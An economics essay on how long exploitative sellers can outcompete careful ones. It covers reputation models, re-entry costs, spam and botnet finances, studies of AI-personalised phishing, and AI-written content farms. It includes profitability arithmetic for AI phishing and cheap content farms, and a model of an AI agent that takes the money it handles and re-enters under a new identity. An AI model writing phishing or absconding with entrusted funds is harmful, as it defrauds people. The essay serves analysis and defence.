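# How long exploitative AI products can outcompete careful ones

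## When exploiting customers pays: the question and the arithmetic

In many markets, sellers know more about a product than buyers do. A seller can then raise its profit by delivering less than it promised, until buyers notice, a platform removes it or the authorities step in. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives sellers new ways to do this. Chatbot users cannot see how carefully the maker tested the product, and people who hire an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks and handles payments on its own, may not know who runs it. Testing and honesty both cost money, so a company that skips them can undercut or outspend one that does not.

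How long can that advantage last, and is it long enough to matter? The answer is relevant to ordinary consumer products and to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies compete with one another while each decides how much to spend on precautions. Answering the question for any one market requires finding out who gained, how long the gain lasted, what ended it and what happened to careful rivals.

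Suppose a shop sells 1,000 phone chargers a month at $10 each. A sound charger costs the shop $9, and a shoddy one, which looks the same but fails early, costs $7. Selling sound chargers is a careful strategy, meaning that the shop bears the cost of quality, honesty or safety now in order to keep earning later. Selling shoddy chargers as sound ones is an exploitative strategy, meaning that the shop earns more now by deceiving or harming customers or outsiders, but loses trust or faces penalties later. The careful shop makes $1,000 a month and the exploitative shop makes $3,000, but only during a window, which runs from the first gain by exploitation until a response by buyers, a platform or the authorities ends it.

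### Why reputation usually restrains cheating

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat business is enough to keep a seller honest. They ignored the courts, assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and let buyers tell one another about bad goods instantly and at no cost. Even then, cheating is more profitable if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of a sound product. If a sound charger costs the shop $9 and sells for $9, an honest shop earns nothing, so it has nothing to lose when its customers leave. It would make more money by selling shoddy chargers for a month and then closing.

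A seller therefore stays honest only if the price is above cost. The reputation premium is the extra profit that a trusted seller earns in each period and loses if buyers catch it cheating. The seller stays honest as long as its future premiums, discounted to today, are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to "protection money" that buyers pay, and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because people trusted them with precious metals.

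Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium must be to stop sellers from cutting quality and taking a quick gain before buyers find out. The formula is easiest to follow in the working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*:

price = cost of high quality + r × (cost of high quality − cost of minimum quality)

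Here r is the interest rate over one period, and buyers discover the true quality one period after they buy. If r is about 2 percent a month, the shop needs a price of $9 plus 2 percent of $2, or $9.04, so a margin of four cents is enough to keep it honest.

If buyers need a year to find out, the necessary margin rises to about 55 cents. If they need two years, it rises to about $1.25, more than the dollar that the shop earns. If they have only a one-in-ten chance each month of spotting the fault, the margin must be ten times as large, 41 cents instead of four. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers struggle to judge even after purchase, and safety is a large part of what a careful AI company pays for. Shapiro's earlier article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards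 good quality with a lag.

### How long the window must be

The comparison can also start from the exploiter's side. Write m for the careful seller's profit per period, M for the exploiter's, T for the number of periods in the window, and δ for the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar due one period from now. The careful seller earns m for ever, and this is worth

m + δm + δ²m + … = m / (1 − δ)

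The exploiter earns M for T periods and then nothing, and this is worth

M(1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives the window condition. Exploitation pays if

M(1 − δ^T) > m

For the shop, m = 1 and M = 3, in thousands of dollars. If δ = 0.98 a month, a dollar a year from now is worth about 78 cents. Exploitation pays once 0.98^T falls below two thirds, which happens when T is just over 20 months. A shop that expects its customers to catch on within a year should stay honest, even though cheating would triple its monthly profit.

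The result depends heavily on δ. The window has to exceed 40 months if δ is 0.99 a month, but only eight if it is 0.95. A start-up that will run out of cash unless it grows quickly discounts the future heavily, so it has more reason to cheat than an established firm with the same margins. In the extreme case, Klein and Leffler point out, a firm whose closing date everybody knows will cheat in its last period however large a premium buyers pay, because it has no later sales to lose.

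AI can lower production costs, which favours the exploiter when only the shoddy product gets cheaper. If the shoddy charger's cost drops from $7 to $4 while the sound one still costs $9, M rises to 6 and the necessary window shrinks from 20 months to nine. But if both versions become a dollar cheaper and the price holds, the window grows to 34 months, because the careful shop keeps earning the extra dollar indefinitely. Product guides are a likely example of the first case, because a language model can write a confident one for almost nothing, while an honest one still requires somebody to test the products.

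Low costs also let a cheating firm expand. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5 percent per period, some price will be high enough to keep firms honest as long as a cheating firm does not increase its output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise sell. They regarded larger jumps as exceptional, since a factory's costs climb steeply when it tries to produce far more than usual. But a seller of digital goods can serve a thousand times as many people at little extra cost, limited only by the number of buyers it can reach. Klein and Leffler also argued that luxurious storefronts and heavy advertising reassure buyers, because a firm that cheats forfeits what it spent on them. That safeguard looks weaker too when a seller can generate a polished website in an afternoon and so has little to forfeit.

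### Coming back under a new name

The window condition assumes that the exploiter earns nothing after buyers find out. Klein and Leffler also assume this, since a firm in their model that has lost its customers cannot start again in the industry under another name. In practice, many sellers can return under a new name, account or website after being caught. This is called re-entry, and it starts a new window.

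Suppose that each return costs F. Ignoring discounting, the exploiter earns MT in every cycle and pays F, so that its average profit per period is M − F/T. This beats the careful seller's m if

T > F / (M − m)

If a new identity costs the shop $6,000, then F = 6 and the window needs to exceed only three months (2.9 with discounting at 0.98 a month). Being able to re-enter cuts the necessary window from 20 months to three, even though the chargers, the price and the speed at which buyers learn stay the same. If a new identity cost $600, the window would need to exceed only nine days.

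| Change to the shop's situation | Window needed without re-entry | Window needed with re-entry |
|---|---|---|
| None (m = 1, M = 3, F = 6) | 20 months | 3 months |
| Shoddy charger costs $3 less (M = 6) | 9 months | 5 weeks |
| Both chargers cost $1 less (m = 2, M = 4) | 34 months | 3 months |
| New identity costs a tenth as much (F = 0.6) | 20 months | 9 days |
| Legal minimum makes the shoddy charger cost $1 more (M = 2) | 34 months | 6 months |

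The legal minimum in the last row helps because it limits how much a seller can save by cheating. Shapiro recommends such standards for this reason, but cautions that they remove cheap goods that some buyers would knowingly have chosen.

F includes both the registration fee and the poor sales that any newcomer, honest or not, has to put up with before anyone trusts it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this burden in a model where strangers meet in random pairs, each can cooperate or cheat, and anyone can take a new name for free. The threat of a general breakdown of trust could keep everyone honest, but it fails once a few people cheat out of malice or by accident. Established players can still discourage fresh starts by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means treating them badly some of the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other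 arrangement does appreciably better in a large population. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced in each period, the dues use up about 5 percent of what full cooperation would yield.

An explicit entry fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out a poor honest person. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that issues each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace. The pseudonym hides the person's identity but stops them from starting over under a new one. Someone still has to check that applicants are distinct people, which is harder when the participants are programs, because one person can run thousands of them.

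A good reputation can cost very little in markets for AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where agents take an identity and collect ratings, on three blockchains. By 13 May 2026 the registries held 173,473 agents. An agent's owner is not allowed to rate it, but can do so by opening another wallet. For the median agent, a single top rating was enough to raise the score to 90 out of 100, and cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain. Between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers shared an original source of funds with other reviewers. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a sign of coordination, but the evidence is circumstantial, since strangers can draw on the same source. There was also little to steal, as the median agent with traceable payments on the cheapest of the three blockchains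 had received 70 cents, and most registered agents offered no working service. The study is good evidence that F can be close to zero, but it did not try to establish whether anyone has lost money as a result.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that handles other people's money. In each period, the agent can either earn its fee or take what it can and start again with a damaged or new identity. A better reputation brings it more money to handle, which raises both its future fees and the amount it could take today. If reputation changes slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when the share of the money it can take exceeds its percentage fee added up over all future periods, with later fees discounted. In the paper's simulations, the agent can take 70 percent of the money and earns a fee of 6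 percent. With those figures, temptation grows with reputation if the agent values income in the next period at less than about 91 percent of the same income now.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. For the shop, a deposit of D adds to the cost of each return, so cheating pays only if the window exceeds (F + D)/(M − m). A $6,000 deposit would double that minimum from three months to six. However, honest agents must tie up money too. Within the limits that Gatta and colleagues set, a larger deposit never makes cheating pay in more situations, but they warn that it could if the deposit were so costly that it used up the honest fee.

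### What counts as long enough to matter

So far "long enough" has meant long enough for the exploiter to earn more overall than it would have by being careful. It can also mean long enough for careful rivals to leave the market or copy the exploiter, or for an advantage or a harm to outlast the correction. A window can be long enough for some of these outcomes but not others.

If a shop cheats for a year before its customers find out, its profits are worth about $32,000 in today's money, compared with $50,000 if it had stayed careful, so cheating was a mistake even from the shop's own point of view. But a careful rival survives only if its savings last until customers find out, and one that loses customers to the cheat and has six months of savings may not. Rivals may suffer even if they lose no customers to the cheat directly. Klein and Leffler note that where buyers cannot tell one producer's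 goods from another's, one seller's bad quality reduces every seller's future sales. If rivals respond by cheating too, they do not all get rich, because buyers come to expect shoddy goods and pay only the price of shoddy goods. The sound product then disappears, even though people would have paid for it.

The exploiter may also keep something after exposure. Lock-in is an advantage, such as a large user base, that survives after the exploitation has come to light. If the shop still earns L per period afterwards, perhaps because customers have bought accessories that fit only its chargers, the condition becomes

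M(1 − δ^T) + Lδ^T > m

With L = 0.5, half of the careful shop's profit, the window the exploiter needs falls from 20 months to 11. If L is as large as m, a window of any length is enough, even if the exploiter is noticed immediately. Some models of a race to build advanced AI work this way, because whoever finishes first keeps the prize. Harm can also persist after buyers leave, as when a fire destroys a house and buyers desert the shop within a week.

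### Harm to people who are not customers

Everything above relies on buyers to punish the seller. Klein and Leffler say explicitly that the only sanction in their model is the customer ending the business relationship. This sanction works when the harm falls on buyers, who learn from experience that the charger was bad and shop elsewhere. Third-party harm falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, so they can't punish the seller by taking their business away.

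Suppose the shop sells only sound chargers, and saves its $2 a unit by having a supplier dump factory waste in a river. Its customers are content, and the people downstream can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't customers. Customers therefore put no limit on T, and without a limit the condition M(1 − δ^T) > m reduces to M > m, so the harmful method wins if it is even slightly more profitable. If the shop passes part of the saving on, buyers have a reason to prefer it, and competition pushes careful rivals towards the same supplier.

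Some customers care about strangers and will boycott a firm that hurts them, and many products harm customers and strangers alike. A charger that catches fire endangers its owner and the family next door, so the owner's complaints protect the neighbours to some extent. Measurements of what companies lose after different kinds of misconduct can help show how far this protection extends. But an AI tool that writes convincing fraudulent letters may serve its paying user perfectly and harm only the people who receive them. Better information for buyers shortens the window when buyers are the victims, but here it helps only if buyers object to the harm. If they don't, the window lasts until a platform or a public authority acts, or until the victims can identify the seller and make it pay.

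## Email spam

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud people. It appeared soon after email did and has lasted for decades, although almost nobody who receives it wants it. Most of the harm falls on people who were never going to buy anything. They lose time and pay for filters, while a few buyers keep the trade going.

### One campaign, from botnet to sale

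*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many spam messages it takes to make one sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's operators sent message templates through relay machines to infected computers, which sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of the relays and changed the links in the templates so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy counted visitors and attempted purchases but took no payment details.

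Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, *Spamalytics* tracked 347,590,389 pharmacy messages. Receiving mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, and filters moved many of those into junk folders. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, nearly always a male-enhancement product. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88. The conversion rate was therefore

28 / 347,590,389 ≈ 0.000008 percent

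or one purchase for every 12.4 million messages. Dividing revenue by messages gives the most that a sender could spend on each message without losing money:

$2,731.88 / 347,590,389 ≈ $0.000008, or $7.86 per million messages

A spammer who advertised somebody else's store kept only about half of the revenue, which lowered the break-even cost to $3.93 per million emails. Botnet owners reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, about 20 times the break-even cost. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, at roughly the cost of employing two or three good programmers. As evidence, they note that the pharmacy emails and the emails that spread Storm's own infection went to nearly the same mix of addresses.

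The eight relays handled about 1.5 percent of Storm's output. Scaled up to all of Storm's output, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending, before the split with the store. That estimate is based on 28 purchases, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns. It is still far below a claim circulating at the time, from a security expert at IBM, that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day".

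### What everyone else paid

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised had gross worldwide revenue of about $200 million a year, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. The revenue estimate used the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated and monitored spam operations. The cost estimate was well below the $50 billion that other authors often cited, but Rao and Reiley noted that the cost would be much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

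The costs were about 100 times the revenue, and this ratio understates the gap because it compares costs in one country with revenue from the whole world. The cost estimate is less certain than the revenue estimate, because nobody can observe costs as directly as researchers observed orders. But it would have to be about 100 times too high for spam's costs to equal its revenue.

Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) object that some people want to receive commercial spam that is neither deceptive nor malicious, which they treat as ordinary advertising. This describes Storm's 28 would-be buyers to some extent, but the other 347 million messages went to people who didn't buy. The sender had almost no reason to leave those people out, because an extra message cost so little.

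### Why reputation did nothing

Recipients could not avoid a sender after a bad experience, because they could not recognise the same sender next time. The Storm botnet sent its messages from tens of thousands of infected computers. Blacklists, which mail providers use to refuse messages from known sources of spam, identified these machines quickly. Of the 40,864 machines that Kanich and colleagues observed, 81 percent appeared on one widely used blacklist. Most of these were on it before the observation began, and half of those added later were added within an hour and a half. But Storm was also adding an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day.

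The advertised websites had to last longer than the machines. Most people who clicked did so within a day of the message going out, but a tenth took between a week and a month. Spammers therefore put a throwaway web address in the message and had it redirect visitors to a more permanent store. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) reported that many web addresses cost less than a dollar each when bought in bulk. At $7,000 a day, Storm's pharmacy campaign would have taken in a dollar every 12 seconds. Because addresses were so cheap to replace, the business as a whole could last a very long time even though each address was useful only briefly.

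The shops cared what their own customers thought. Levchenko and colleagues placed more than 100 orders with spam-advertised shops, and almost every order that went through resulted in a delivery, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). A shop that took the money and sent nothing would have lost repeat orders, and its customers would have asked their banks to reverse the payments, which would have endangered the shop's own account. Repeat business therefore restrained these sellers, as Klein and Leffler predicted, but only in how they treated paying customers.

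### Payment processing as the weak point

One order from the study shows how many services a spammer needed. On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a Russian web address registered nine days earlier, and a machine in Brazil served the shop's pages. The shop belonged to a Russian affiliate programme, an organisation that runs stores and pays spammers a commission for customers. The checkout page came from Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

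Levchenko and colleagues asked which of these services would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months, sorted the linked websites by affiliate programme, and used their purchases to identify each programme's bank. Web hosting was the easiest to replace, since spammers could choose among thousands of companies and millions of infected computers. Domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, seemed harder to replace because a single one had registered almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised sites, but spammers had switched registrars easily in the past.

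Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and one of them, an Azerbaijani bank, handled over 60 percent. To calculate these shares, the researchers assumed that every website in a programme used the same bank as the sites where they had bought goods, which held with two exceptions. Few banks would knowingly accept such merchants, and opening a new account took days or weeks of checks. Shops also could not easily do without card payments, because only Visa and Mastercard reached enough customers in Western countries.

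Banks that served high-risk merchants commonly held back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a store that lost its account usually lost this reserve too. Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies, presented a breakdown of spam-business finances in which profit was 16.3 percent of revenue. At that margin, losing a tenth of six months' sales would cost a store nearly four months of profit.

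### What happened when the card networks acted

The card networks' contracts already forbade merchants to sell goods that were illegal in the buyer's country (Krebs on Security, 2012). From 2010, owners of counterfeited brands agreed with the networks on a faster way to complain. An investigator bought something from a suspect shop and used the payment record to identify the bank that had collected the money. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which warned the bank and could fine it. In June 2011, Visa also tightened its rules for online pharmacies and increased its fines.

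In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years by repeatedly buying from them. They could see when a merchant account fell out of use and whether the next purchase from the same programme succeeded. Most of the accounts they knew brand owners had complained about disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

| What happened after an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, pharmacies (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
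|---|---|---|---|
| Programme used another account at the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Programme moved to a new bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

The complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but put far more software sellers than pharmacies out of action. The numbers are small and brand owners did not choose their targets at random, but McCoy and colleagues had other evidence that the trade in counterfeit software had collapsed. One programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this success to persistence. Brand owners complained about every known software programme, and complained again when it moved to a new account, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason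 to accept these programmes.

Two software programmes kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products. Only a brand's owner had standing to object, and the owners of the other brands on sale had not organised to do so.

The pharmacies were bigger and more profitable, and they faced less comprehensive complaints. They adapted in ways that cost them sales. Some demanded a scan of the customer's identity card to keep investigators out, and one spammer complained that only about 10 percent of orders now went through. Others replaced brand names with generic names that few customers knew. Many disguised what they were selling. About a tenth of pharmacy payments carried the wrong merchant category in 2010, and about 70 percent did by mid-2012. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), payment processors that served counterfeiters were sharing lists of suspected investigators to refuse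 their orders. Payment cut-offs can raise the price of re-entry from a dollar for a web address to more than $1 million for some forfeited reserves, but they work only while somebody keeps making test purchases.

### Filters and honest bulk senders

Filtering reduced spammers' income per message. Kanich and colleagues found that the large webmail providers stopped nearly all of the Storm spam sent to test accounts, although many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective protection. Spammers responded to blacklists by moving from their own servers to botnets, and to filters that recognised repeated text by varying each message. They also sent more, and one estimate put the total at over 120 billion messages a day in 2008. A spammer whose messages are blocked nine times in ten can keep the same income by sending ten times as many, if the extra messages cost almost nothing to send.

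Honest bulk senders stayed in business but bore costs that spammers avoided. Commercial mailing services charged roughly ten times as much per message as botnet owners did. An honest company also keeps the same name and web address for years, so mail providers can penalize it for past conduct. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to prove which domain the mail comes from and keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent. Mail providers now resemble the trusted intermediary that Friedman and Resnick proposed, since they track senders over time and treat unknown ones with suspicion.

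### Phishing written by AI

Phishing is email that tricks people into giving up a password, opening a harmful file or sending money. Spear phishing uses personal details about the recipient to make the message more convincing. It used to be slow because somebody had to research every target, but language models can now do this research and write the message for a few cents.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) compared tailored and generic phishing emails by sending harmless ones to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Earlier large field experiments with AI-written phishing had not tailored the message to each recipient. For one group, a program searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a tailored message. Ten percent of these recipients clicked on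 the link, compared with 3.9 percent of those sent a generic message. Emails personalised by hand did better, with 24 of 99 recipients clicking, but writing 100 of them took nearly 12 hours. The automated ones took 45 seconds and cost less than three cents each. Czybik and colleagues used small, freely available models and regard their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher rates. In a study of 101 volunteers, 54 percent of those sent a fully automated email clicked, as did 54 percent of those sent an email by human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing was 12 percent. Each group had only about 25 people. The volunteers had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and told the researchers where they worked or studied, which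 probably made them easier to fool than people who weren't expecting any emails. The university experiment is the better guide to how strangers respond.

Neither experiment measured how much money a click brings in. Heiding and colleagues estimated revenue by multiplying their click rate by the share of clicks that end in a payment and by an industry figure of $136 per successful attack. They took the payment share from legitimate online shops, using 2.35 percent in the middle case. In that case, a phisher who could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour makes $98 an hour more by using AI. Their headline finding, that AI can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, comes from this model.

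The result depends heavily on the click rate. With the 10 percent that Czybik and colleagues measured, the same formula gives a gain of about $14 an hour instead of $98. At that rate, the phisher would need about 69,000 targets, up from about 10,000, to recover the $16,120 that Heiding and colleagues estimate the tool costs to build. If only 0.6 percent of clicks lead to a payment, the lowest rate they consider, the phisher would do slightly better in an ordinary job.

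| | Storm's pharmacy spam (2008) | AI-personalised phishing (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a million messages | just under $80 (reported price) | about $30,000 |
| Messages that led to a click | 0.003% | 10% |
| Sender's income per success | about $49 | $136 (industry figure) |
| Success rate needed to cover that cost | 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Success rate achieved | 1 in 12.4 million | not measured |

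An AI-written email costs thousands of times more than a Storm message earned, so personalisation would make no sense for selling pills to everyone with an email address. It is profitable when each success earns a lot and many recipients click. If 10 percent of recipients click, about one in 450 clicks has to bring in $136 to cover the cost of the emails.

Official statistics do not yet show how much AI has added to phishing. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI reports in which phishing incidents more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so AI can explain little of that rise. Security companies publish more dramatic numbers. Czybik and colleagues quote a claim by Barracuda Networks, which sells email protection, that spear phishing makes up 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. Even if that figure is right, it reflects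 the value of personal targeting in general and does not show who or what wrote the messages.

The remedies that worked against pill sellers only partly work against phishing. A phisher who steals passwords needs no merchant account, so complaints to Visa can't shut the business down. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 phishing emails that passed through it. Language models may be better filters. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly classified 97 percent of 381 emails and raised no false alarms. Screening a thousand emails cost $3 to $9, depending on the model. That is less per message than an attacker spends on writing one, but the defender must also pay to screen all the legitimate mail. Czybik and colleagues recommend assuming that some people will click and limiting the damage, for example by requiring a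 second proof of identity so a stolen password isn't enough to log in.

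## Content farms, from Demand Media to AI-written websites

A content farm is a website that publishes large numbers of cheap pages, draws readers from search engines and shows them advertisements. Unlike a spammer, who sends people messages, its owner waits for them to search and tries to have a page near the top of the results. The pages are free to read, so a bad one wastes only a few minutes of the reader's time, and many readers never notice which site they were on. A bad reputation therefore does little to hurt a farm, and how long it can outcompete more careful sites depends mostly on how long a search engine keeps ranking its pages highly.

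### Demand Media's $15 articles

Demand Media, a Californian company founded in 2006, ran the best-known content farm. Its software analysed what people typed into search engines and picked topics that would attract advertisers and cost little to cover. Freelancers claimed the titles online and wrote the articles, most of which went to the how-to site eHow. By January 2011, about 13,000 freelancers were producing more than 5,000 articles and videos a day, and an article of a few hundred words paid about $15, according to a Bloomberg article reproduced by RealClearMarkets (2011). In Time's *Working for the Web's Big Content Machine*, the reporter earned $15 for tips on recovering data from a hard disk, $15 for explaining how to repair burnt carpet, and $7.50 for finding out whether giraffes are sacred.

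According to Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2011, the annual report that it filed with US regulators, its own sites earned $13.45 per thousand page views in 2010. The number of views needed to recover a writer's fee was therefore

$15 / $13.45 × 1,000 ≈ 1,115

That takes three years at one view a day, and the company also had to pay editors and run the sites. It could wait because instructions for hanging a door do not go out of date. But it needed search engines to keep sending readers long after it had paid the writer.

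Demand Media's content revenue rose from $108 million in 2009 to $153 million in 2010. The company, which also sold domain names, still made a net loss in both years. Its managers preferred a measure of profit that came to $62 million in 2010, but this left out the cost of articles that the company had recorded as long-term investments.

Demand Media went public on 25 January 2011 at $17 a share. The price reached $22.61 the next day, which valued the company at $1.9 billion, more than the New York Times Company. Existing shareholders received about $80 million from shares they sold in the offering, before Google acted against content farms.

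It is debatable whether this strategy was exploitative. The Bloomberg article called the typical piece "coherent but uninspired", and the company said that editors checked facts and references. But Fortune (2010) described a complaint by the venture capitalist Bo Peabody, who had searched Google for how to roast a chicken and found an "absolutely useless" eHow recipe at the top. Bing's top result came from Epicurious, a food site that presumably paid its writer a lot more. Nobody had lied to the reader, but Google had ranked a cheaply made page above a better one.

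### Google's Panda update

Google changed its ranking system on 24 February 2011, 30 days after the share sale, in an update that became known as Panda. The update noticeably affected 11.8 percent of searches in the United States, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). It ranked sites lower if they copied others or added little of value, and higher if they had original research and reporting. Google had been working on the problem for more than a year. It checked the update against the few dozen sites that people blocked most often through a browser extension, and found that the update dealt with 84 percent of them.

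The first version of Panda did not reduce eHow's visibility in search results. Fortune (2011) cited data from Sistrix, a company that estimates how prominently websites appear in those results. eHow's score rose from 270 to 310, while the score of Mahalo, a rival content farm, fell. On 11 April, Google extended Panda to all English-language users and, in some cases, began to take account of which sites people had blocked. Google (2011) said the new signals affected only about 2 percent of US searches, but this update did hurt eHow.

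Estimates of the damage varied. Sistrix reported that eHow's visibility had fallen by 66 percent (Search Engine Land's *Panda Update*), which Demand Media called "significantly overstated" (Adweek's *Demand Media*). Its objection had some merit, because Sistrix measured positions in search results, not visits. Hitwise, which tracked where people went after leaving Google, estimated that eHow's share of this traffic had dropped by 29 percent, and the share of all Demand Media sites by 40 percent (Search Engine Land's *Hitwise Data Pegs Panda Impact On Demand Media Sites At 40%*). Google searches supplied about half of eHow's page views, so a 29 percent loss would remove roughly a sixth of the total.

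Google also supplied many of the ads on Demand Media's sites, and the two companies shared the revenue. Google demoted eHow even though doing so may have cost it some income.

### How long the window lasted

Demand Media's window lasted about five years, from its founding in the spring of 2006 to the second version of Panda in April 2011. The end of that window showed in the share price much sooner than in the accounts. The shares fell from a peak of $27.38 in the second quarter of 2011 to a low of $5.24 in the fourth, less than a third of the offer price. Yet page views on the company's own sites rose 26 percent from 2010 to 2011, and content revenue rose 34 percent.

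The decline in readers took longer. eHow had 70.5 million US visitors in March 2011 and 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. By February 2014 it had about 30 million (Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2013). Under a later, narrower definition, content revenue peaked at $208 million in 2012 and fell to about $74 million in 2015.

Panda explains only part of that fall. Between 2013 and 2015, visits to the company's content dropped 16 percent, but revenue per visit dropped 55 percent. Advertising rates had fallen, more people were reading on phones, where ads earned less, and the company had chosen to show fewer ads on some pages. It had also deleted many of its weaker articles.

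Demand Media changed its name to Leaf Group and expanded into online art sales. Graham Holdings agreed to buy it for about $323 million (Graham Holdings, 2021), a sixth of what the company was worth on its first day of trading. This overstates the loss, because the company had since spun off its domain-name business. eHow was still one of the group's brands, according to Flashes & Flames' *Graham buys Leaf Group*, so the site outlived its window by at least a decade. The founders and early investors had time to profit, but most people who bought shares in early 2011 and held them did not make a profit.

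### The cost of an AI-written page

A language model can replace the $15 writer for a few cents. Czybik and colleagues generated tailored phishing emails for less than three cents each, including the web research. An article might cost more because it is longer, or less because it needs no research. If it also costs three cents and earns as much per view as Demand Media's pages did in 2010, it pays for itself after three views.

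Suppose someone builds a farm of 10,000 such pages and pays about $10 a year for the web address. The table compares it with a farm of the same size that pays human writers.

| | Articles at $15 | AI-written pages at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10,000 pages and an address | $150,010 | $310 |
| Views needed to recover the cost | 11.2 million | 23,000 |
| Time needed at 1,000 views a day | 31 years | 23 days |

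A thousand views a day across 10,000 pages is only one view per page every ten days, on average. AI-written farms can therefore survive on traffic that would never have paid for a human writer. The example assumes a high income, though. Advertisers may pay much less today, advertising networks may refuse the site, and a new site may have to wait before it ranks for anything. If each view earned a tenth as much, the site would take 230 days to recover its cost.

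Cheap pages also make it cheap to start over with a new site. Demand Media had too much invested in eHow to abandon it, so after Panda it changed how it produced articles and tried to win back its ranking. The owner of a $310 site can build another one. In the window condition, the cost of a new identity therefore falls from a large part of the company's value to less than a month's advertising income.

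### Google's rules and the 37-day "spam cycle"

In March 2024, Google added "scaled content abuse" to its spam policies. The rule forbids publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software write them. Google allows AI-written pages if they help readers.

Google's automated systems look for spam all the time. On its help page, Google defines a "spam update" as a notable improvement to these systems. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and those that are fixed may still take months to recover.

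Google released five spam updates between March and early December 2026. The first came on 24 March (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)*, 2026) and the second on 24 June (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). The third came in August, and Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) gives its exact times. The fourth began in September (Schwartz, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, 2026) and took nearly 14 days to finish (Rijo, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, 2026). The fifth had begun by 8 December (Schwartz, *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, 2026).

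| Update began | Days since the previous one began | Time to take full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | – | 19.5 hours |
| 24 June | 92 | a few days (Google's forecast) |
| 18 August | 55 | 2 days 16 hours |
| 24 September | 37 | 13 days 16 hours |
| 8 December | 75 | one to two weeks (Google's forecasts) |

In October, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that spam cycles had shrunk to 37 days. That matches the gap between the August and September update launches, but it was the shortest gap of the year and the next was twice as long, so there is no regular 37-day cycle. The gap also doesn't measure how long a farm survives, because a site may open the day before an update and last one day, or it may survive several updates.

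A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the share of farms that each update catches. Suppose that a farm starts at a random time, that each update catches it with probability p, and that Google catches farms in no other way. Its average life is then

average wait for the next update + (1 − p)/p × average gap between updates

The four gaps in the table average 65 days, and the average wait from a random date to the next update is 36 days. The wait is more than half the average gap because a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap. If every update catches every farm, the average farm lasts 36 days. If each update catches half of them, the average is about 100 days, and if each catches a tenth, it is about 20 months.

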